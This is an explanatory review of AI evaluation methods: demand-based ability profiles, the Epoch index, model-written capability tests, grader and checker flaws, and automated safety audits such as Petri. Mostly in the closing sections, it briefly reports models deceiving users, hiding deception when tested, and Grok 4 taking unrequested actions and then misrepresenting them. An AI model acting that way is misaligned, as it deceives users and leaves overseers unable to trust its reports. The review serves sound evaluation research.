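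As a rule of thumb, each step up the scale means that a tenth as many people could solve the item. Nearly everyone can solve an item at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The rule is meant to make level 4 in logic comparable with level 4 in chemistry, but Zhou and colleagues set the levels by judgement, guided by education statistics, and have not calibrated them by testing people. One of their own examples fits badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds can do this, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that only one person in 1,000 can.

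The team collected items from 20 benchmarks, mostly published at AI conferences in 2024, which contain 63 tasks. GPT-4o assigned each item a level on each of 18 rubrics, which include three examples per level. The final set has 16,108 items and 289,944 ratings. An item's demand profile is its list of 18 levels, and a benchmark's demand profile shows how its items are spread over the levels of each scale.

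To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items for each rubric, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took the majority view. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. Researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good, but that standard is lenient, since two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would score about 0.83. People outside the project might also agree with GPT-4o less often than these researchers did.

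### From test results to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on each scale from its own answers, without using other models' results. For knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on all the items.
2. For each level, keep the items with that rating for natural science and no higher rating on any other scale. This makes it less likely that the model failed them for some other reason.
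3. Calculate the share of these items that the model passed at each level.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results.
5. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It passed 62% of the 3,785 items that remained after step 2. If the benchmark contained 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. This stability is the main advantage of measuring ability over using an ordinary score, which changes whenever somebody adds harder or easier items.

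The team drew up ability profiles for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better in logic and mathematics, as expected, but also in understanding other minds, though that result rests on only about 300 items. Removing some of the items with similar demands left a set of 6,179, which produced nearly the same profiles.

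### Setting a task against a model

One of the 15 models is DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model. The table compares three of its abilities with the demands of a typical item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the plausible demands of an item from OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems. Zhou and colleagues put the olympiad demands at around 4, with some at 5.

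| Scale | Model's ability | School problem | Olympiad problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 | 4 |

A rough prediction subtracts the demand from the ability on each scale and converts the difference into a probability with the logistic function σ. The probabilities are 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99 for the school problem, and 0.38, 0.57 and 0.55 for the olympiad problem. If the model needs all three abilities and each can fail independently, its chance of success is the product of the three probabilities, or 88% for the school problem and 12% for the olympiad problem. The model actually scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation uses one invented olympiad item and ignores the other scales.

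The other scales matter for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, a set of easier olympiad problems, but the model scored slightly lower on it (59.1% against 61.8%). This may be because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, as its demand profile shows.

Zhou and colleagues tested a formula of this kind on all 19 numbers. It uses a type of average instead of a product, so a strength can partly make up for a weakness. The formula needs no training, but its predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

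### How accurate the predictions are

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It takes an item's 19 numbers and returns the probability that the model will pass. The researchers compared this approach with two predictors that use the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses an average of the numerical codes for the question's words. The other is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

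The table gives average results from Zhou and colleagues, weighted towards stronger models. The first figure in each cell is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an item the model passes than to one it fails. Random guessing would give 0.5. The figure in brackets is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word codes | Fine-tuned Llama |
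|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (3) | 0.84 (4) |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 (2) | 0.74 (5) | 0.79 (8) |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 (4) | 0.48 (11) | 0.69 (12) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks items as well as the demand-based predictor does, but it takes about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds for the predictor. The demand ratings have a clear advantage on new benchmarks, where the word codes do worse than guessing. A benchmark's average score, the usual basis for predictions, cannot distinguish one item from another.

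A single difficulty rating is a fairer baseline. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained a predictor on that rating alone. The predictor's AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. The detailed ratings therefore improve AUROC by about 0.11 on familiar and new tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, which most resemble the untested uses that an evaluator wants to know about.

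Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for the general public, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83.

The items were also tidier than most real requests. The team excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones, and removed items that GPT-4o judged ambiguous or wrongly marked. It dropped a further 12% because two judge models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. This filtering reduces errors in the data but also removes many of the cases that would be hardest to predict.

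### Benchmarks that test something else

Demand profiles can also show whether a benchmark tests the ability it is supposed to test. Zhou and colleagues look for items whose demand levels for that ability average at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1, and whose average level for every other ability is below 2.

None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. Only five varied enough in even one of the abilities their designers named. The Civil Service Examination, for example, is meant to test logical reasoning, but its items varied mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they required. The items in three tests of reasoning about time varied mainly in how much everyday knowledge they required. Those in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied mainly in how much the model had to search through patient notes.

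The criteria are strict, and their thresholds could have been set differently. A test made up entirely of very hard logic problems would fail the first criterion because its items are all alike, even though it tests logic. Doctors have to find the relevant figures in a patient's notes, so a test of medical calculation without that step would isolate calculation better but be less realistic. The results are most useful as a warning that a benchmark's name may not fully describe what it measures. A low score on MedCalcBench could mean that a model calculates badly or that it overlooks details in long documents, and a developer would fix these two problems in different ways.

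The profiles also show gaps in coverage. Most of the 20 benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. An evaluator could rate the items in an existing programme the same way, before running any model on them, and write new items for the levels that have none.

### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the opposite approach and gives each model a single score for general capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates it from published benchmark results and tests of its own. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, each model has a capability C, and the expected score is

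σ(s(C − D)).

This resembles the formula for a single item in item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of the item. Software fits all the values at once to a table in which most models have results on only some benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

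Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 150 should score 50% on it, one at 160 should score 73% and one at 170 should score 88%. Epoch needs results on at least four benchmarks to place a model on the scale, so an evaluator can use the index with very little testing. Evaluators can also use it to compare models over several years, during which individual benchmarks become too easy to be useful.

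When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation group. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete in about half of attempts. A single number can therefore track general trends well, even for kinds of work that differ from most of the tests used to calculate it.

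The index is much less informative about a particular task. Epoch gives the example of a model that scores 160 on mathematics but only 155 overall. A specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. The weaknesses of the underlying benchmarks also affect the index, as do developers' efforts to do well on popular ones. The index cannot predict scores on a new benchmark until some models have taken it, because the formula needs the benchmark's difficulty and slope, whereas ADeLe needs only the text of the questions.

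### How many abilities models have

A single index works best if models differ mainly in one respect, and several statistical studies suggest that they do. Zhou and colleagues discuss two factor analyses of models' benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general factor, while Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ren and colleagues' single score for general ability is also consistent with models differing mainly in one respect.

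Zhou and colleagues object that such results depend on the models and benchmarks studied, as Hobbhahn and colleagues had warned. The two factor analyses used the same method within a few months of each other but reached different results. ADeLe's ratings help explain how a study could miss an ability. If hardly any benchmark requires spatial reasoning, it cannot appear as a separate factor, however much models differ in it.

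Their other objection is that models' abilities are uneven. Small reasoning models can be strong in logic and weak in knowledge, but if a general factor explained performance, a model would tend to be strong in both or weak in both. Until 2024, most models did not reason at length before answering, so separate scales for reasoning might have revealed little, but these scales became informative when reasoning models arrived. A list of abilities based on the earlier models' scores could have left reasoning out.

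But ADeLe's results also give some support to the other side, because a predictor that used only 6 of the 19 numbers did almost as well on new benchmarks as one that used them all (AUROC 0.742 versus 0.747). Zhou and colleagues reply that no fixed selection would suit every model. For example, logical reasoning was the second most useful scale for predicting Meta's models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's.

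Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Factor analysis counts the ways in which existing models differ. Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would need one and not the other, even if every current model is equally good at both. One or two factors may be enough to rank today's models, but predicting whether a model can do an unfamiliar job also requires knowing what the job demands, and more scales make it possible to describe those demands precisely. The additional scales would also help if a future model's abilities were distributed differently.

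### Agents, stronger models and the choice of rater

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written questions with short answers that a judge model can check. When an agent instead spends hours repairing software, its early decisions affect what it has to do later, so a rater who sees only the original request cannot know all the demands. Small errors also accumulate, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete 50 steps without an error only 61% of the time. ADeLe's volume scale captures some of this, since it rates how long a competent person would need. But Zhou and colleagues have not tested the method on agents, images or robotics, which they leave to future work.

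Ability is hard to estimate for stronger models because the test items stop at level 5. There are few items at that level, and the best of the 15 models, none of which is newer than early 2025, already passed many of them. Ability estimates above 5 are extrapolations. To make the curve fall, the fitting procedure adds an artificial point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail, and gives it as much weight as all the real data together. The estimate for a model that passes most level-5 items therefore depends heavily on this assumption, which no real items test.

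The predictions were also worse for the reasoning models, which are closest to those in use today. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.71 for o1, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of hard items and propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. Those items would also have to be rated, and the human raters already had trouble with questions outside their expertise.

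The choice of rating model seems to matter less, provided the rater is reasonably capable. The AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.75 when GPT-4o rated the items, 0.74 with DeepSeek-V3, and 0.71 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, and rating the items itself could have made its results look more predictable. But it was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 rated the items, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Removing items on which judges disagreed about GPT-4o's answers may also have made it more predictable.

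### Propensities with an ideal range

ADeLe assumes that more of an ability never hurts, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on ADeLe, adapt the method to propensities in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*.

One of their examples asks whether the model would prefer a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average, these options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so only a model with a moderate attitude to risk picks the best option. Each item therefore has a range of suitable values, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. In this example, on a scale of risk aversion, the range is −3 to 1. For a model with propensity θ, the chance of success is

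P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

The first σ falls towards 0 when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. The slope a is steeper for narrower ranges, and A makes P equal to 1 in the middle of the range. With the paper's settings and a basic slope of 1, a model in the middle of the range, at −1, has a 100% chance of success. A model at the upper limit of 1 has a 54% chance, and a model at 3 has a 4% chance. If u is infinitely large, the second σ disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary one for capabilities. To estimate θ, the evaluator finds the value that best fits the model's successes and failures over many items.

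Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the limits for four propensities: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They wrote easy multiple-choice questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect bias rather than a lack of ability, and pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other. The method could measure how far each model had shifted, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than either alone.

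These four traits differ greatly from the propensities that matter most for safety. A preference for red is easy to induce and to see in a multiple-choice answer, whereas a tendency to deceive users may appear only in rare situations, and a model that recognises the test may hide it. The formula also predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, but deception can help it succeed. For example, a sales agent that lies to a customer may close the deal, and an evaluator who scored only the sale would record a pass.

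## Using models to write capability tests and find unexpected abilities

ADeLe's demand profiles can show that a programme has no hard items on spatial reasoning, but somebody still has to write those items. Human authors are slow and expensive, and they tend to test what they have already thought of. Language models can write thousands of items for a few hundred dollars. Some researchers also let them choose the topics, hoping to find abilities and weaknesses that nobody has thought to test.

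Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) presented an early large collection of such tests. It used language models to generate 154 datasets, many of them yes-or-no questions about a tendency such as seeking power. Crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with 90–100% of the answer labels. In these tests, for example, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. The models wrote the questions, but people chose most of the behaviours to test.

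### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, hand over the choice of topic as well. In their system, ACD, one model proposes tests for a subject model, which can be a copy of itself. Each test is a short Python program with two related tasks, instructions for the subject and a scoring function. The system repeats these steps:

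1. Show the proposer the code of one earlier test and summaries of others from an archive. At the start, the archive holds only trivial tests, such as repeating "Hello, world!".
2. Have the proposer write a new test.
3. Try the test on the subject and show the proposer the result. The proposer can then correct mistakes or change the difficulty, in up to five rounds.
4. Use embeddings to find the five most similar tests in the archive, and have GPT-4o decide whether the new one is interestingly different. Discard it if not.
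5. Run the subject on the test five times and store the result as a success or a failure.

Code does the scoring if a task has a single correct answer. Otherwise GPT-4o acts as the judge model.

In the main experiment, too, GPT-4o both proposed the tests and took them. It kept 1,330 of 5,000 proposed tests, in 25 groups that ranged from Sudoku to contract drafting. The run cost $450, or about $0.10 per proposal and $0.34 per test kept. According to the automated scores, GPT-4o succeeded on about 89% of the tests, but on only 55% of those in advanced mathematics.

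Lu and colleagues paid people online to check the results. The raters considered 92.2% of the tests clear and valid, and comparing the automated scores with theirs gave an F1 of 0.86. F1 here combines the share of automated passes that people confirmed with the share of human passes that the automated scoring also gave. On ordinary F1, an automated judge that passed every answer would also reach 0.86 if three-quarters of the answers were correct. Lu and colleagues describe their scores as class-balanced, and with equal numbers of right and wrong answers such a judge would get only 0.67.

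The human raters and the automated judge agreed least on the tasks that people rated very difficult. GPT-4o's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder when people scored the answers, but hardly changed when the judge scored them. The raters had at most two minutes per task, so some of their verdicts on hard tasks were probably wrong too. Still, the pattern suggests that the judge marked too many wrong answers as correct where mistakes were hardest to spot.

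### Surprises that need a second look

Neither crowdworkers nor the model could reliably pick out the surprising results. The crowdworkers called 37% of them surprising, and the model's choices often differed from the researchers'. Lu and colleagues therefore selected the paper's highlights by hand. Some are convincing, such as GPT-4o answering 10 instead of 12 when told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4.

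Other highlights are doubtful. The paper reports that GPT-4o solved a new variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle. But the version in the appendix has the same 15 clues as the zebra puzzle that *Life International* magazine published in 1962, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer. In a supposed failure, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" unchanged, which is arguably right, because by then the sentence no longer contained "dog" in lower case.

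One of the reported successes may be a mistake. The task was to design a language for the Resonants, an imaginary species that navigates by echoes in a dark ocean, but the answer in the appendix is about the Chromavores, who live on a gaseous planet and communicate through electron spin. This may be an editing mistake, but if the judge saw this answer, it passed a reply to a different question.

### What the discovery rate measures

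Near the end of the run, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still passed the novelty filter, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that ACD had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities. That is probably true, but the 20% is only an estimate of how likely the next proposal is to pass the filter. A proposer that combined 50 topics with 50 formats could write 2,500 different tests, and a lenient filter might accept most of them even if they all required the same few abilities.

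Two more runs, each also with 5,000 proposals and GPT-4o as the filter, suggest that the number of discoveries depends more on the proposer than on the subject.

| Proposer | Subject | Tests kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 |

Llama3-8B is much weaker than GPT-4o. It solved 28% of the puzzles written for it, while GPT-4o solved 70% of those written for GPT-4o, yet the number of tests kept was nearly the same for both models. Replacing the model that proposes the tests more than doubled the number kept. Nine of Claude's 46 groups of tests have "quantum" in their names, including one for quantum-inspired music. These nine groups contain 633 tests, which differ from the rest of the archive but add little evidence about how models handle the requests that Clio found in real conversations.

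Three shorter runs with different random seeds covered similar topics. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a stable signature of the subject's capabilities, but a proposer that tends to suggest the same topics would produce the same result. They recommend using several proposers, which would also help show which topics are missing. If a second proposer's tests mostly resemble those already in the archive, the two have probably covered most of what either can propose. Claude's tests covered most of GPT-4o's topics and added some that GPT-4o had missed.

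### Choosing the next capability to test

ACD tests every proposal it keeps. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, present a system called ACE that first maps a domain and then decides which parts are worth testing:

1. A writer model divides the domain into areas and the areas into capabilities, each with a name and a short description.
2. The system converts each description into an embedding of 512 numbers and reduces these to two, which give the capability's position on a map of the domain.
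3. The system tests the subject on two capabilities chosen at random. Each test uses about 100 tasks that the writer model has written and solved.
4. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores, which gives a predicted score and a level of uncertainty for every other capability.
5. A selection rule picks the next capability. The system tests it, adds the score to the data and returns to step 4 until the budget runs out.

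A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats scores as correlated, and more strongly so the closer two capabilities are on the map. A common choice for the correlation is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between them and l controls how quickly the correlation fades. For an untested capability,

predicted score = m + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(s − m)

variance = v − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here s is the list of scores so far, m is the overall average, and v is the variance before any testing. K holds the covariances among the tested capabilities, k holds the covariances between the tested capabilities and the new one, and σ² is the noise in each score. With a single noiseless score s, and v set to 1 so that k is a correlation, the prediction is m + k(s − m) and the variance is 1 − k².

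Afkanpour and colleagues compare two selection rules. ALM, from David MacKay, picks the capability with the largest variance. ALC, from David Cohn, picks the one whose test would most reduce the average variance of the untested capabilities. Suppose four untested algebra topics have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.3 with a tested topic, while a fifth untested topic is uncorrelated with the rest. The variance is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 for each algebra topic and 1 for the uncorrelated one, so ALM picks the uncorrelated topic. Testing that topic removes only its own variance of 1. Testing one algebra topic removes its own 0.91 and about 0.55 from each of the other three, or 2.57 in total, so ALC picks an algebra topic.

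The formula for the variance doesn't contain the scores, so both rules spread the tests over the map. An evaluator who wants to find failures needs a different rule that concentrates tests in areas where the model is doing badly.

For their experiment in mathematics, Afkanpour and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to generate 78 capabilities in ten areas, with 8,529 tasks. They tested models on all of them to check ACE's predictions. ACE chose capabilities to test from one half of the list and predicted o3-mini's scores on the other half. As it tested more capabilities, the prediction error fell at a similar rate under both rules, but ALC reduced the uncertainty faster. They compared only these two rules. Random selection would have been a useful third, since it is hard to beat when shortening benchmarks.

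### When similar descriptions have different scores

ACE reduces the number of tests needed only if capabilities with similar descriptions have similar scores. This held for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on factoring polynomials (0.95) and symmetric polynomials (0.90), but not on epsilon-delta proofs (0.85) and epsilon-delta limits (0.41), which use the same formal definition of a limit.

Suppose the model's average score is 0.70 and the correlation within each pair is 0.9. The Gaussian process would use the factoring score to predict 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.925 for symmetric polynomials, which is close to the real score. It would use the proofs score to predict 0.835 for limits, which is more than twice the real score. Its variance for limits would also be low, so neither selection rule would prioritize testing them.

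The pattern in the polynomial pair does not hold for another model, OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 0.44 on factoring and 0.01 on symmetric polynomials. The near-zero score may be due more to the format of its answers than to weak algebra. Grading may also explain some of the gap between limits and proofs. All five models in the detailed results, including the weakest, scored 1.0 on four capabilities involving proofs and formal logic, so either the tasks were very easy or the judge was very lenient. Topic descriptions contain no information about these effects of answer format and grading.

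Research on individual questions also casts doubt on the assumption. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) reports mostly weak correlations, between about 0.05 and 0.3, between how close two prompts' embeddings are and how similar models' results on them are. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Gaussian processes to estimate Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates on nine benchmarks from 1% of the questions. When they measured similarity from the raw text, the estimates were worse than random sampling on seven benchmarks, with an average error of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for random sampling. When they measured it by whether other models tended to pass or fail the same questions, the average error fell to 1.5 points, and the estimates beat random sampling on all nine. But the second method requires other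 models' results on the same questions, which do not exist for a capability that a writer model has just invented.

Huang and colleagues also use a Gaussian process to search for failures. Their program selects questions that the subject will probably get wrong, favoring those it is least certain about. It gives these to a writer model as examples and asks for a harder question on a different topic. Without the change of topic, examples about counting apples tend to lead to more of the same. The method found failures at about two to five times the rate of other methods that generate questions.

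### Wrong answers in the answer key

A model that writes a question usually writes the reference answer too, and it can get the answer wrong. ACE has o4-mini check each of its own solutions in a separate pass. Afkanpour and colleagues solved 180 of the problems by hand and found 8 wrong reference answers. The automatic check had rejected 7 of those 8, along with 14 correct answers, which left one wrong answer among the 159 problems that passed.

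One error in 159 is a good result, although the true error rate could be as high as 3%. Several of the inspected topics, such as spatial puzzle cubes, are also not among the 78 in the main experiment. The check may also make the finished test easier than the one the model wrote, if a model is more likely to reject a correct solution when the problem is hard.

A safer method is to have a program calculate the answer. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), which builds on ACD, requires this for tasks in mathematics and programming. *BeyondBench* (2025) uses algorithms to generate the problems as well as the answers. For a puzzle with several solutions, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another, its software finds every solution and accepts any of them. This works well for puzzles and calculations, but no program can compute the right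 answer to a request for legal advice.

### Tests that favour their author

Wrong reference answers add noise and can also favour the model that wrote them. For example, a model may wrongly list a drug as safe in pregnancy when it writes the answer key, then give the same answer when it takes the test. It would score a point, while a model that gave the right answer would not.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this advantage with seven models. They calculated each model's relative score by dividing its score by the average score of a reference group, then compared its relative scores on its own test and on a test written by people. A model that scores 66% when the group averages 60% has a relative score of 1.10. Models' relative scores were higher on their own tests by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Wrong answer keys accounted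 for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from the choice of topics and the style of the questions.

The proposed remedy is to have several models write the test together. The models pool their ideas for topics, rephrase one another's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. The final test takes more questions from models whose results agree with those of the whole group. This method raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. It cannot correct a mistake that all the models share, and giving more weight to agreement could reinforce such a mistake.

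The bias is larger when the same model also does the grading. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first. Claude ranked its own translations an average of 0.55 places higher, out of three, than the other two models did.

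When an independent program did the grading, Claude's advantage on its own texts shrank to 0.09 places, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 0.29 to 0.24. Independent grading therefore doesn't always remove the bias, because a model can also have an advantage in translating its own prose. Selecting more varied texts only partly reduced the bias. Xu and colleagues found it mainly in languages that the models write poorly, and they consider a frontier model a reliable tester of much weaker ones.

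*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Evaluators can limit this bias by using test-writing models and judges from developers other than the tested model's, and by checking whether the ranking changes when a different model writes the tests. The main ACD experiment has a weak design by this standard, because GPT-4o wrote the tests, took them and did much of the grading.

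### Testing models stronger than the writer

ACE's writer model has to solve every problem it writes, so a problem beyond its ability will either be given a wrong answer or be dropped from the test. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) also notes that more capable models write substantially harder problems from the same prompts. Relying on the writer model's ability is a serious limitation when testing a new frontier model, which may be stronger than any model available to write the test.

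Some problems are easier to write than to solve. A writer can choose a complicated function, differentiate it and ask for the integral of the result, and software can check any proposed answer by differentiating it. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to write hard problems, including integrals, and keeps only those that a separate verifier accepts. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), a model instead rewrites solved problems. It removes clues that would let a solver recall a textbook method, and tries to make as many models as possible in a fixed group fail. The rewritten problem must keep the same answer and remain solvable, so the rewriting model cannot succeed by making it ambiguous.

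Checking a solution can also be easier than finding one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models assess their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly. A somewhat weaker model may therefore still usefully check a stronger one's work.

Science is harder to test in this way because each question needs suitable data and a realistic setting. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the idea for a task from the procedure for building and verifying it. It revises tasks to make them harder for current agents, and draws on earlier revisions to propose new ones.

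*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a way to grade answers once nobody can write a trustworthy answer key. Evaluators would accept an answer if no critic could demonstrate a specific flaw in it within a fixed budget. People or models would have to check only the alleged flaw, such as one false step in a proof. An accepted answer could still be wrong, particularly if the critics are much weaker than the model that produced it.

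### Checking the work of agents

Testing an agent requires an environment as well as a question, and often a program that checks what the agent did. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generates such environments automatically and includes a small set that matches the scale of a human-written benchmark, so that researchers can compare the two. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides 20 real agents, each with five test scenarios, for measuring how well models write evaluation code.

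Checking programs written by models often reject correct solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the checkers on 4,993 correct and incorrect solutions. The best model under common conditions, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that rejected 94.6% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the correct ones. If an agent succeeded in 80% of attempts, these checkers would give a success rate of about 55%. Across all 19 models, the share of correct solutions accepted ranged from 21% to 70%.

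The models did worst on tasks in which an agent changes something in an app or database. On average, their checkers accepted only 28% of correct solutions to these tasks, compared with 79% for tasks that only require calling the right functions. In one task, an agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that permitted only the actions on a list, and the list left out a harmless query about past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them.

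In the records of nine models, 88–96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. A system like ACD would record such a task as a weakness of the subject model, even though the checker was at fault. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its overall score, which rose 0.5 points in one software setup and fell 1.3 in another. On this scale, 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

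Running each checker on a solution known to be correct would expose many of these faults. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) makes this part of writing each task. The model that writes the task also writes a program that carries it out on a copy of a website, which shows that the task is possible and supplies the expected result. Yin and colleagues recommend testing each checker on several different correct solutions, because a checker that accepts its author's method may still reject another.

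Checkers in established benchmarks need the same scrutiny. Before their experiment, Yin and colleagues audited 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks and excluded 45 because of confirmed faults. The excluded tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. In 35 of those 37, the software counted skipped tests as passes.

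## Automated audits of safety behaviour

A program can check whether an agent submitted the right credit-card application, but it could not easily detect whether the agent misled the customer. Behaviour like this often develops over several turns, whereas safety benchmarks such as AIR-Bench and AILuminate send the model only one message. Human testers can hold longer conversations, but they are slow and expensive.

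In an automated audit, a language model called the auditor plays the user, invents the results of any tools that the subject model calls, and steers the conversation towards situations in which the subject might behave badly. One or more judge models then score the transcripts.

An audit can look for new kinds of bad behaviour or measure how often a known kind occurs, and a method that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other. Suppose a model lies in 5% of conversations of a certain type. If an auditor can rewind the conversation and make 20 attempts at each scenario, it will see at least one lie in 64% of scenarios (1 − 0.95²⁰). This is a good way to discover that the model lies, but the 64% mostly reflects the number of attempts. Anthropic released one tool, Petri, in October 2025 to look for new behaviours, and another, Bloom, in December 2025 to measure known ones.

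### Exploring with Petri

A Petri audit starts from a seed, a written instruction describing the situation the auditor should create. The auditor sets up the situation, sends the subject a message, reads the reply and decides what to do next. It can continue, go back to an earlier point and try something else, or write the opening words of the subject's next reply and let the subject finish it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) explains that these features allow an auditor to adapt to the subject's responses.

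Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. In some of the new scenarios, several AI agents have a chance to collude. In others, the subject receives private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing, or gains access to another model without safety constraints. Unlike in open-ended capability discovery, people choose the scenarios, but the auditor decides how each one unfolds. Anthropic advises seed writers to draw on real incidents and to test each seed on a few models. Older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are useful for this because they misbehave more readily.

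For the published results, two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran all 181 seeds on every subject model. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored the 362 transcripts for each subject model from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse and taking drastic action that nobody requested. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 scored high on deception, partly because it repeatedly acted on its own initiative and then misrepresented what it had done when the user asked. Separate tests for initiative and honesty could easily have missed this combination.

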